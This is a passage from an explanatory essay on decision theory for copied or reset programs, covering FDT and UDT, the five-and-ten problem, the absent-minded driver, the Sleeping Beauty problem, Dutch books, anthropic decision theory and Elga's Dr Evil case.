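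He asks why the agent doesn't make the more modest supposition that it is the kind of agent that cooperates in this situation. Such agents are possible, so no contradiction arises. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines running a different decision function. They reply that the agent would also have to imagine its predictors responding as though its real function had changed, which brings back the original problem. The reply also works for copies, because an instance that supposes only that it is a cooperator still needs a reason to suppose the same of the other.

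The five-and-ten problem shows how an impossible supposition can lead to a bad decision even in a trivial choice. A program that knows its own code can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It looks for proofs about what it would get in each case, then takes the note with the higher proven payoff. Suppose it first proves the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." It then takes the $5. The statement is now true because the program never takes the $10, and logicians count an "if" sentence as true whenever its condition is false.

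Such a proof can exist. According to Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. The program can prove from its own code that finding a proof of the statement first would make it take the $5, which would make the statement true. The statement is therefore provable.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that avoids this problem. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and performs the first act that provably leads to one of them. With the two notes, it first considers the outcome of getting $10, proves that taking the $10 note leads to it, and takes that note. The agent can never prove that it will refuse an act. If it did, it could also prove that the act leads to the best outcome, because anything follows from a contradiction. It would then perform the act it had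 proved it would refuse.

This protects only a program reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein also apply the procedure to a program that always answers "Low", in a game where High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. Since the program provably never answers "Medium", the procedure can prove that "Medium" would be worth 3, and may select it as the best answer. The procedure also requires determining which statements have proofs, and no computer can do that in general. Nor can it handle outcomes that are only probable. Soares and Fallenstein regard the procedure as unsatisfactory.

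All this counts against FDT as a finished theory more than against cooperating with a copy. An EDT agent can cooperate without supposing anything impossible, provided it isn't already certain what it will do. If it is certain, the other act has probability zero and the usual formula leaves that act's value undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that CDT also requires supposing something impossible, because a CDT agent imagines its act changing while its decision function stays the same. Schwarz disagrees, saying that in the situation the agent imagines, its function returns the other act too. But then a causal decision theorist has to explain why the copy, which runs the same function, doesn't also switch acts in that situation.

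### Which systems compute the same function?

The philosopher William MacAskill made a different objection in a 2019 critique of FDT. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then reverses its sign. If the foreigners use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, both calculators are doing the same sums in different notation. MacAskill thinks that nothing in the machines themselves determines which description is correct. If he is right, there may be no fact about whether two systems compute the same function, and so no fact about what an FDT agent should do.

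One reply is that the agent doesn't need to settle the matter. On either reading, anyone who knows what one calculator shows can work out what the other shows. Similarly, a program that always does the opposite of the agent depends on the agent's function as much as a copy does, and the agent can plan for it. Yudkowsky and Soares also say they take no position on what computations ultimately are.

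This deals with the calculators but not with every case. Almost any physical process can be interpreted loosely enough to count as computing almost anything, so an FDT agent needs some principle for ignoring most of those interpretations. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent should recognise its own algorithm when someone has written it in another programming language or deliberately disguised it. This problem doesn't affect cooperation between exact copies, because two instances of one file on identical machines run the same algorithm under any sensible interpretation. It matters much more for rewritten programs, rough imitations and humans.

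In an example from Schwarz, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father, in effect an earlier copy of him, faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. An FDT agent in his position therefore has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent has none and is better off. The case is troubling because the man already knows that he exists.

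### Copies that are not quite copies

Two instances rarely receive exactly the same input. Suppose the operator tells one instance that it is player A and the other that it is player B. The program could then follow the rule "cooperate as A, defect as B", so the lopsided outcomes are possible again. Before an instance learns which player it is, it would average 2.5 points under this rule, compared with 3 if the program always cooperates. But an instance that knows it is B would get 5 points under the rule.

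Whether B should cooperate depends on how much of its reasoning also takes place in A. If its label plays no part in that reasoning, B's choice still determines A's. But if B defects because it is B, A has no corresponding reason to defect. In the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, an agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single act, which they say makes a difference in some dilemmas with several agents. An agent that ignores its label when choosing the best policy cooperates in both roles.

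Random numbers weaken the connection further. Suppose that with probability s the copy reaches its choice by the same reasoning as the agent, and that otherwise its random seed determines its choice, with both options equally likely. The choices then match with probability s + (1 − s)/2, which is above 5/7 only if s is above 3/7, or about 0.43. With $1 million and $1,000 at stake, s only has to be above 0.001.

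An EDT agent may defect against its copy even when the two usually agree. Suppose a program cooperates 90% of the time, and each instance draws its own random number. The two instances agree 82% of the time, which is above 5/7. But each cooperates with probability 0.9 whatever the other does, so the agent's choice is no evidence about its copy's choice. An EDT agent that knows this expects 2.7 points from cooperating and 4.6 from defecting, so it defects.

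The result is different if the program chooses the probability itself and both instances then use it. If r is the probability of cooperating, each instance expects 1 + 3r − r² points. This equals 2.89 at r = 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 3 at r = 1, so the program does best by always cooperating.

Experience after the copying also makes the instances' choices less correlated. Suppose that each day there is a 10% chance that something one instance sees will permanently end the correlation, after which the copy is as likely to cooperate as to defect. The correlation then survives n days with probability 0.9ⁿ. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points, an EDT agent should cooperate for the first eight days and defect from the ninth. With $1 million and $1,000 at stake, it should cooperate through day 65.

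An operator could estimate the figures for EDT by running many pairs of copies and recording how often each combination of choices occurs. An FDT agent would also need to know why the choices match, because only matches produced by a shared computation count. Soares and Fallenstein say that a full theory would have to explain how a change in one algorithm's output affects every other algorithm, including those that resemble it without referring to it. They had no such explanation, and three years later Yudkowsky and Soares still described this as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

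## Should an agent that forgets follow the plan it made beforehand?

An agent can also face a copy of itself that runs earlier or later. If an operator runs a program twice on the same input and clears its memory in between, the two runs are related in the same way as copies on separate machines. The program then has a form of imperfect recall called absentmindedness, meaning that it faces the same decision point more than once in one course of events and can't tell the occasions apart.

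Two economists found a case in which an agent that forgets seems to have a good reason to abandon the plan it made before it started. One would expect the agent to keep to the plan, since it wants the same things as before and has learned nothing it didn't foresee.

### The absent-minded driver

In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) describe a driver who sits in a bar at night and plans his trip home. To get home he has to take the second exit off the highway, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both, he can't turn back and has to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

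If he can't make random choices, he has only two plans. Always leaving is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. Neither gets him home. Like the program that had to press the left button in exactly one of two rounds, he does better by choosing at random each time. If he continues with probability p each time, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

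$$4p(1-p)+p^2=4p-3p^2$$

A fair coin gives him 1.25 on average. The best value of p is 2/3, where the slope 4 − 6p is zero, and this raises his average to 4/3.

An operator can put a program in exactly this position by running it once and, if it answers "continue", running it again with no record of the first run. Deck and Sarangi tried to produce the same condition in people in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab* (2006).

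### Why the plan looks wrong at the exit

Suppose the driver adopts the best plan, reaches an exit and checks his reasoning. In 300 trips under this plan, he would reach the first exit 300 times and the second exit 200 times. He can't tell these 500 visits apart, so he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first exit. (People disagree about how to form such beliefs, as they do in the Sleeping Beauty problem, but the driver's difficulty also arises under the main alternative.)

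He now considers choosing a new p, which he would also use at the next exit if there is one. If he is at the first exit, he expects 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, he gets 4 for leaving and 1 for continuing, so he expects 4 − 3p. Overall he expects

$$\tfrac{3}{5}(4p-3p^2)+\tfrac{2}{5}(4-3p)=1.6+1.2p-1.8p^2$$

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8. Keeping to p = 2/3 gives 1.6, so he wants to switch. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every exit averages 1 per trip, compared with 4/3 under the original plan.

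If he switches to the new plan, three in four of his visits to an exit would be to the first one, and the same reasoning would then lead him to switch again, to p = 1/2. The only plan this reasoning would not lead him to change is to continue with probability 4/9, which gives an average payoff of about 1.19.

The conflict is sharper when the driver has no coin to flip. His best plan is then to continue at every exit, which makes him equally likely to be at either one. Leaving now would be worth 2 on average and continuing 1, so he wants to leave. But if he would leave at any exit, he must be at the first one, where he should continue.

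### Does the driver's choice settle what he does at the other exit?

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that there is no paradox. They argued that a driver at an exit decides only what to do there, though he knows that whatever reasoning he uses will also apply at the other exit. He should therefore assume that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, and compare his two acts at this one:

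- leave: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- continue: 3/5 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

Leaving and continuing are worth the same, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. No other plan is stable in this way. If he expected to continue at the other exit more often than this plan requires, he would prefer to leave at this one, and if he expected to continue less often, he would prefer to continue.

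Piccione and Rubinstein had included this calculation in their own paper, but they didn't accept it as the only correct approach. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they report that Aumann and colleagues thought the driver would need wizardry to control what he does at the other exit. They ask what "mysterious psychic process" would convince the driver that changing his mind is a one-off event, when he knows that he will face identical circumstances later. They agree that committing to the best plan in advance is the right rule, but they doubt that there is a single correct account of how the driver should reason once he is on the road.

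The same dispute divides CDT from its rivals over copies. A CDT agent treats the p it uses at the other exit as fixed. An EDT agent treats choosing a p now as evidence that it chooses the same p at the other exit. Under FDT, one function determines p at both exits, so the agent chooses for both at once. If the driver is a program that an operator resets between identical runs, the two values of p have to match, as with exact copies.

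An EDT or FDT agent would not repeat the driver's mistake, although it too assumes a single p for both exits. The driver applied his new p only to the exit ahead, not to the one he might already have passed. The figure of 3/5 is correct only for someone who has been continuing with probability 2/3. If his choice holds at every exit, it also affects how likely he is to reach the second one. An FDT agent calculates the expected payoff of the whole trip for each p, which is 4p − 3p², and chooses 2/3.

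An EDT agent reaches the same answer if it considers whole trips. Every trip reaches at least one exit, so being at an exit doesn't rule out any kind of trip. The agent therefore keeps the original probabilities of 1 − p, p(1 − p) and p² for the three ways the trip can end. If it counts visits to exits instead, it assigns probability 1/(1 + p) to being at the first exit and chooses p of about 0.53, for an average payoff of about 1.28 per trip.

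So each theory needs a matching way of forming beliefs. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) pairs CDT with counting visits and EDT with counting trips. Under either pairing, an agent that follows the best plan never has a reason to depart from it. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) likewise finds that the two pairings generally lead to the same decisions in the Sleeping Beauty problem.

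The driver's preference for 1/3 would make sense in a different situation. Suppose an engineer picks one of the 500 visits at random and can reprogram the driver from that point on. Lowering p from 2/3 to 1/3 would then raise the expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8, because the change wouldn't affect what happened earlier. But a program that makes this change whenever it reaches an exit will make it at the first exit of every trip, so its average payoff will be 1.

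Aumann and colleagues' defence of the plan also depends on the coin. Without a coin, a CDT agent has no stable plan. If it expects to continue at the other exit, leaving now is worth 2 and continuing is worth 1. If it expects to leave there, continuing now is worth 4 and leaving is worth 0. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox appears at full strength in this version. An EDT agent that counts trips does have a stable plan, as does an FDT agent. Each compares continuing at both exits, worth 1, with leaving at both, worth 0, and continues. This favours EDT and FDT as guides for a program that can't use random numbers, although a causal decision theorist can reply that leaving just once would have a higher average payoff.

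### When random choices help

An agent with perfect recall that faces no opponent never needs to randomise. Piccione and Rubinstein show that the same is true of an agent that forgets, as long as it isn't absentminded. If the agent meets each decision point at most once, its expected payoff is linear in the probability of taking an act there, so randomising is never better than choosing the best act. The absentminded driver may use p twice in one trip, so his expected payoff includes p² and can be highest when p is between 0 and 1.

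The agent has to make a fresh random choice at each exit. If the driver tosses a coin once in the bar to choose between always continuing and always leaving, he never gets home. A program would have the same problem if the reset also restored its random number generator, because it would then draw the same number at both exits.

The program would do even better if its two runs differed reliably, even if the difference didn't show which run came first. The economist Itzhak Gilboa suggested treating the driver as two agents, either of whom may be called on first. As Piccione and Rubinstein point out, one agent could always leave while the other always continued. They would get home half the time and average 2, which the original driver can't achieve with any plan.

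Tewolde and colleagues give a more practical example. A company runs a recommendation program on many phones that can't communicate during the day, and it wants to learn what people like. If every phone follows the same deterministic rule, all the users see the same content and the company learns very little, so each phone should choose content at random.

### Stable plans that are not the best

In the driver's problem, only the best plan is stable for a CDT agent, but in other problems worse plans can be stable too. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of stable plan. A plan is a CDT equilibrium if the agent can't gain by acting differently on a single visit to a decision point. It is an EDT equilibrium if the agent can't gain by acting differently on every visit to that point. The best plan is always an EDT equilibrium, and every EDT equilibrium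 is also a CDT equilibrium, but neither statement holds in reverse.

Suppose a driver faces three identical exits and receives a payoff of 6 for leaving at the third and nothing otherwise. Always leaving is a CDT equilibrium because if he continues just once, he only reaches the second exit, where he leaves and gets nothing. An EDT agent would abandon this plan because tossing a fair coin at every exit has an expected payoff of 6 × 1/8 = 0.75.

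A similar failure occurs in the original story if a stranger at each exit offers the driver 1.5 to give up the trip. The driver values the trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 1.6 when he reaches an exit, because trips that reach the second exit are worth more on average and he counts them twice. A CDT agent that expects to follow the original plan at the other exit therefore turns the offer down, but a driver who accepted would get 1.5 on every trip instead of averaging 4/3.

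An EDT agent avoids both failures because each problem has only one decision point, and an EDT equilibrium is always a best plan in such problems. With two distinct decision points, an EDT agent can also settle on a worse plan. Suppose an agent chooses left or right, forgets its choice, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second choice. It gets 2 for going right both times, 1 for going left both times and 0 otherwise. If it expects to go left the other time, it does best to go left this time, so always going left is an equilibrium under both theories, and would be even if going right both times were worth a million. A UDT agent goes right both times.

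### How hard is it to find a good plan?

For a single agent with perfect recall, a computer can find the best plan in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Forgetting makes this much harder. The expected payoff of an agent that forgets is a polynomial in the probabilities it chooses, such as 4p − 3p² for the driver. Tewolde and colleagues show that any polynomial can arise as such a payoff, so finding the best plan is as hard as maximizing an arbitrary polynomial over the possible probabilities.

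The results for one agent, when it needs a very precise answer, are as follows.

| Kind of plan | What makes it stable | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan | No other plan has a higher expected payoff | NP-hard |
| EDT equilibrium | No gain from a change on every visit to one decision point | PLS-complete, if the number of acts at each point is limited |
| CDT equilibrium | No gain from a change on a single visit | CLS-complete, at least where a lower bound on visit frequencies is easy to find |

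Computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve all the problems in any of these classes in polynomial time, and that CLS problems are easier than PLS problems, which are easier than NP-hard ones. Tewolde and colleagues show that a computer can find an approximate CDT equilibrium in polynomial time, and also an approximate EDT equilibrium if the number of acts is limited. But estimating the value of the best plan remains NP-hard, even to within a tenth of the range of payoffs.

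CDT equilibria are easier to find because they are the points at which no slight change in the probabilities gives a first-order gain. A program can look for one by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting the probabilities in whichever direction raises the expected payoff fastest. This may not lead to the best plan. In the left-right problem, a program that starts by nearly always going left will end up always going left, for a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

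Forgetting causes further trouble when the agent has an opponent. Tewolde and colleagues describe a penalty taker who picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again just before kicking. She can score only if she picks the same side both times. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper can exploit it. If she picks at random each time, her two picks often differ, and she would do better to settle on one side. So there is no pair of strategies that neither player would want to change. Deciding whether a game with forgetful players has such a pair is, in general, believed to be harder than the NP-complete problems, but every such game has a CDT equilibrium.

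## What should an agent believe when it may be one of several identical instances?

A program that an operator has reset can know exactly how an experiment works and still not know which run it is in. Similarly, the absent-minded driver can't tell which exit he is at. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, people disagree about what an agent with this kind of uncertainty should believe, even before it has anything to decide.

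### The Sleeping Beauty problem

On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it, so she can't tell the wakings apart. She knows all of this in advance. Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, asked what probability she should give to heads when she wakes. Halfers answer 1/2 and thirders answer 1/3.

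In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a drug returns Beauty's beliefs to what they were on Sunday. An operator can do the same to a program by running it from the same saved state, once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails.

Armstrong notes that long-run frequencies don't determine whether to count wakings or experiments. In 1,000 experiments there would be about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails, which is why many people find 1/3 obvious, but half of the experiments would still have heads. The same choice arises in scoring Beauty's answers. If she is penalized by her squared error at every waking, she does best by always answering 1/3, whereas 1/2 is best if she receives only the average penalty for the experiment.

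Elga's own argument for 1/3 compares the possible awakenings in pairs and doesn't rely on counting. Suppose Beauty learned that the coin had landed tails. Monday and Tuesday would look the same to her, and the same facts about the world would be true on both days, so she should think them equally likely. Suppose instead she learned that it was Monday. The researchers could just as well toss the coin on Monday night, since they always wake her on Monday. Heads would then be the result of a fair coin that nobody had tossed yet, so she should give it a probability of 1/2. It follows that when she wakes knowing neither fact, she should give heads-and-Monday, tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday a probability of 1/3 each.

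The best argument for 1/2 is that Beauty has learned nothing about the coin. On Sunday she gave heads a probability of 1/2 and was certain that she would wake up in just this way, and waking rules out neither result. David Lewis defended this answer in 2001, assigning 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to each of the two wakings after tails. An awkward consequence is that if Beauty then learns it is Monday, the standard rule for updating beliefs raises her probability of heads to 0.5/0.75 = 2/3, even if the coin has not been tossed yet. Other halfers, known as double halfers, keep it at 1/2 on Monday too, but they have to give up the standard rule in this case.

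Elga points out that his answer also has an odd result. On Sunday, Beauty is certain that on Monday she will give heads a probability of 1/3, without having learned anything new or reasoned badly in the meantime. On Sunday the right answer is plainly 1/2, although one would expect her to adopt the probability she foresees at once. Elga explains the change by arguing that on Monday, unlike on Sunday, what day it is bears on how the coin landed.

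Halfers face a similar problem when the wakings differ in some irrelevant way. Suppose the researchers show Beauty a red sheet of paper on one day and a blue sheet on the other, and toss a second coin to decide the order. Before she opens her eyes, there are four equally likely combinations of the two coins. Seeing red rules out only the one in which the first coin landed heads and Monday's sheet was blue. The first coin landed heads in one of the remaining three, so on the usual version of the halfer's rule, the probability of heads falls to 1/3. It also falls to 1/3 if she sees blue. *A challenge for halfers* calls it "absurdly irrational" to stay at 1/2 while knowing that whichever sheet she sees will justify a lower figure.

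*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes a version of the halfer's rule that avoids this. Beauty treats her present waking as a random draw from the wakings that actually happen, so her credence stays at 1/2 whichever colour she sees.

The problem is worse for programs, whose runs often differ slightly. If each run reads a random number with n equally likely values, the usual halfer rule gives heads a probability of 1/(3 − 1/n). This is 1/2 when n is 1, 0.4 when n is 2 and about 0.334 when n is 100. A number unrelated to the coin should not have this effect, which is a good reason to prefer the thirder's answer to the usual halfer rule.

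Someone could instead accept that the answer changes when something identifies the day. *Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2*, a forum post, defends a credence of 1/2 in heads for an AI whose entire mental state and experiences on Monday repeat exactly on Tuesday. Such an AI can't pick out one day by calling it "today", so the post rejects arguments that treat "today is Monday" and "today is Tuesday" as alternatives. If something such as a black marble on the nightstand identifies the day, the usual arguments for 1/3 apply. But Elga can reply that the two runs are still separate events, even if the AI can't tell them apart.

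### When copies replace awakenings

Armstrong uses a version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that involves no sleep or memory loss. An operator tosses a coin and starts one instance of a program if it lands heads, or two instances in identical surroundings if it lands tails. Each instance knows the procedure but can't tell whether another instance exists.

These instances have no belief from Sunday to keep, so halfers need a more general rule. Under the self-sampling assumption, an instance gives each possible world its ordinary probability and then treats itself as a random draw from the observers in that world, so the probability of heads is 1/2. Thirders use the self-indication assumption, under which an instance treats itself as a random draw from all the observers who might exist. There is one observer if the coin lands heads and two if it lands tails, so the probability of heads is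 1/3.

Raising the number of copies makes the thirder's answer harder to accept. If the operator starts a million instances after tails, a thirder is 99.9999% sure of tails before looking at anything, while a halfer stays at 1/2. The thirder can reply that if the operator repeated the experiment many times, nearly all the instances would be in tails runs. The halfer's rule also requires deciding which observers to include in the draw. If the draw includes many outside observers, the halfer's answers approach the thirder's.

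### What a bet on tails reveals

Suppose that at each waking, Beauty may pay x for a ticket that is worth 1 if the coin landed tails. Buying every time costs her x after heads and earns her 2(1 − x) after tails, because she buys two tickets. Her expected gain, as judged on Sunday, is

$$\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12\cdot 2(1-x)=1-1.5x$$

Buying is therefore worthwhile up to a price of 2/3. Whether Beauty follows this plan when she wakes depends on her belief and her decision theory. If she uses CDT, she counts only the ticket in front of her. If she uses EDT, she treats buying now as a sign that she also buys on the other day, so she counts two tickets if the coin landed tails.

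| Belief and theory | Expected gain from buying, as judged on waking | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder, CDT | ⅔(1 − x) − ⅓x = ⅔ − x | 2/3 |
| Halfer, EDT | ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 1.5x | 2/3 |
| Halfer, CDT | ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x | 1/2 |
| Thirder, EDT | ⅔ × 2(1 − x) − ⅓x = 4/3 − 5x/3 | 4/5 |

At a price of 0.6, the halfer who uses CDT turns down a plan that would earn 0.10 per experiment. At 0.7, the thirder who uses EDT buys, expecting to gain about 0.17 at each waking, but loses 0.05 per experiment on average. The thirder who uses EDT counts the second waking twice, once in the probability of tails and again in the number of tickets, while the halfer who uses CDT doesn't count it at all. The halfer who uses EDT and the thirder who uses CDT each count it once.

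Someone who sees Beauty stop buying at 2/3 therefore can't tell whether she is a thirder who uses CDT or a halfer who uses EDT. Settling only one bet per experiment doesn't help. If the researchers cancel the purchase from one of the two tails wakings, chosen at random, buying is worthwhile up to 1/2, and both of these agents stop there. The halfer who uses CDT stops at 1/3 and the thirder who uses EDT at 2/3. An observer would need other evidence about her decision theory, such as whether she cooperates with an exact copy of herself in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If she uses either CDT or EDT and cooperates, she must use EDT, so a limit of 2/3 on the original ticket would show that she is a halfer.

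A UDT agent keeps to Sunday's plan and buys up to 2/3, whatever it believes on waking.

Decision theory may also affect which belief is right. Schwarz considers which updating rule Beauty should adopt. After tails, she can be confident she follows the same rule on both days. He suggests the right rule might depend on whether one assesses the choice by EDT or CDT.

### Bets that lose whatever happens

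Philosophers often test beliefs by looking for a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one although together they guarantee a loss. In 2004, Christopher Hitchcock constructed one against halfers. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 if the coin lands tails. At each waking, he sells her a bet that costs 10 and pays 20 if it landed heads. A halfer who uses CDT considers each bet fair, and with a tiny bonus added she would prefer to accept it. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 and wins 10, and if it lands tails, she wins 15 and loses 10 twice, so she loses 5 either way.

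As Conitzer explains, other philosophers noticed that a halfer who uses EDT escapes. When she wakes, she expects the second bet to gain 10 after heads and lose 20 after tails, because after tails she would accept it on both days. That averages −5, so she declines it.

The bookmaker must not take advantage of information that Beauty lacks. Another set of bets that Hitchcock discusses shows how easily this rule can be broken by accident. On Sunday, Beauty buys a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 on heads, and on Monday one that costs 20 and pays 30 on tails. A thirder would accept both and lose 5 however the coin lands. But the loss is certain only if nobody offers the second bet again on Tuesday. If Beauty knew that, she could infer from the offer that it was Monday, and she would refuse. Hitchcock therefore has the bookmaker sleep, wake and forget along with her. If the agent is a program, the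 bookmaker can be another program that the operator resets at the same time.

In 2010, the philosopher Briggs proved that thirders who use CDT and halfers who use EDT are both safe from sure losses. They accept the same bets, because a thirder multiplies the probability of a world by the number of wakings in it, while an EDT agent multiplies the payoff by the same number. Thirders who use EDT are not safe. For example, Beauty might accept a bet on Sunday that gains 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails, then another bet at each waking that loses 20 on heads and gains 5 on tails. The second bet looks fair to her, at ⅓ × (−20) + ⅔ × 10 = 0, because she counts the gain from both tails wakings. But together the bets lose 5 whether the coin lands heads or tails.

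The proof assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. Conitzer found a case where her information differs and a bookmaker can guarantee that both halfers and thirders lose money if they use EDT. The researchers always wake Beauty on both days, and only the colour of her room varies. One coin makes Monday's room white or black. A second coin makes Tuesday's room either grey or the opposite of Monday's colour. Before the experiment, the bookmaker sells her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands "grey". In each white or black room, he sells her a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin landed "opposite".

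| Second coin | First bet | Bets in white or black rooms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| Opposite | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |

Suppose Beauty wakes in a white room. Of the four equally likely combinations of coin results, she can rule out only the one with a black room on Monday and a grey room on Tuesday. Each of the others has exactly one white room, so halfers and thirders agree that the second coin landed "opposite" with probability 2/3. If she uses CDT, she values the payout at 22 and won't pay 24. If she uses EDT, she reasons that she would accept in a black room too, since the colours play symmetrical roles. She then expects to gain ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = 4, so she accepts. By the same reasoning, she accepts in every black room.

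Before the experiment, the expected result of always accepting the second bet is a loss of 3. EDT makes the bet look profitable because Beauty counts what she would win in a black room but has ruled out the one case in which she would lose money there. A UDT agent keeps that case in its calculation, so it takes only the first bet and gains 1 on average.

An EDT agent could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable unless she has a special reason to think that colour matters, and he imagines a brain examination showing that colour has no influence on her decisions. A developer could check a program's code for such an influence. The argument also works without memory loss. Conitzer describes two Beauties who are psychological twins and bet from a joint account. One wakes when the original Beauty would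 have woken in a white room, and the other when she would have woken in a black one. If they use EDT, they lose in the same way.

This undermines a common defence of halfers. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) answers Hitchcock's bets by arguing that CDT is unsuitable for the Sleeping Beauty problem. But a halfer who adopts EDT instead is safe only if all the wakings are identical, and a program's input could easily include a clock reading or a machine's name that makes them differ. Thirders who use CDT avoid Conitzer's sure loss, but CDT agents can still settle on a poor plan, as they do with three identical exits.

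Another response is to deny that a sure loss shows any fault in the belief, and *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* defends halfers this way. This response is more plausible if the losses come from how an agent values acts. Conitzer's case supports that explanation, because halfers and thirders have the same beliefs in the white room and only the EDT agents lose.

### Deciding without settling the probability

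Armstrong's anthropic decision theory avoids the disputed probability by using only the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2, the agents' goals and the link between their choices. Identical copies facing the same offer will either all buy or all refuse, so the agent compares those two outcomes.

The result depends on how much the copies care about one another, and identical code doesn't determine this. Armstrong gives the example of two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. Similarly, two instances that each want money for "me" want it to go to different instances.

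Suppose an operator has two machines, A and B. The operator runs an instance on both if the coin lands tails, and on just one, picked at random, if it lands heads. Each instance may buy the ticket for x. The table shows what buying is worth to an instance on machine A, depending on what that instance cares about.

| What the instance cares about | Heads, A runs (¼) | Heads, B runs (¼) | Tails, both run (½) | Highest price |
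|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total winnings of all instances | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | 2/3 |
| Average winnings per instance | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| Only the instance on machine A | −x | 0 | 1 − x | 2/3 |
| Itself, or the sole instance if only one runs | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |

At a price of 0.6, altruistic copies buy if they care about the total. Copies that are selfish in the sense of the last row refuse, because they don't count tails double. But a copy that cares only about its own machine buys, since it loses nothing when heads leaves that machine idle. Armstrong links these two kinds of selfishness to views of personal identity based on psychological and physical continuity, respectively. He doubts that selfishness is a stable concept for agents that can redefine it.

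Outsiders also affect altruists who care about average welfare. Including one outsider in the average raises the most they will pay from 1/2 to 4/7, or about 0.57. Including ten raises it to about 0.65, and it approaches 2/3 as the number grows. The self-sampling assumption has a similar problem over whom to include in the draw. Here the problem is whose welfare to count, which a designer can at least settle by choosing the program's goals.

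Armstrong's argument for altruistic copies assumes that an agent can commit its future selves to a plan if they remember the commitment and share its goals. For cases where nobody existed before the copies, he adds that how a problem came about shouldn't affect the choice. Selfish copies don't share goals, so he needs a further principle, that agents should make the same choices in any two situations that offer the same possible joint choices and the same payoffs to each agent. A causal decision theorist can object that this principle builds in EDT's treatment of copies. Armstrong replies that selfish agents would benefit if all of them followed it, but that benefit alone doesn't give a CDT agent a reason to follow it once the other copy exists.

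Armstrong extends the theory beyond exact copies using a self-confirming linking, a restriction on agents' joint choices that comes true if they all believe it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who believe they will choose alike both cooperate, which makes their belief true, whereas two who believe they will choose differently both defect, which makes it false. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. If some copies value the ticket at 0.05 more than its face value, the copies can still treat their choices as linked at prices below 2/3, where all of them buy. When agents could gain different amounts, they also need a fair way to divide the gains, which the theory doesn't provide.

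Anthropic decision theory helps a designer specify what a program does, but it doesn't settle Elga's question. If a user asks the program how likely heads is, it still has to give a number. Armstrong would say that probability is the wrong tool here, but a thirder can accept every decision his theory recommends and still think that 1/3 is the correct number to report.

### Dr Evil and his duplicate

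The examples so far are about an unknown coin toss. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, Elga considers an agent who knows all the relevant facts except which individual he is. Dr Evil is safe in a battlestation on the Moon and plans to attack the Earth. He receives a message saying that his enemies have made a perfect duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. The duplicate receives the same message.

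Nobody can reach the real Dr Evil, so he could ignore the threat if he were sure who he was. Elga argues that he can't be sure. *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* sets out Elga's principle that anyone confident that the world contains several individuals in states indistinguishable from his own should think himself equally likely to be any of them. Dr Evil should therefore assign a probability of 1/2 to being the duplicate.

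Suppose the attack is worth 100 to him if he is on the Moon, torture is worth −1,000, and surrender is worth 0. If he cares about what happens to himself, whoever he is, carrying on has an expected value of ½ × 100 − ½ × 1,000 = −450, so he should surrender. CDT is enough for this result, because his own surrender would prevent his own torture.

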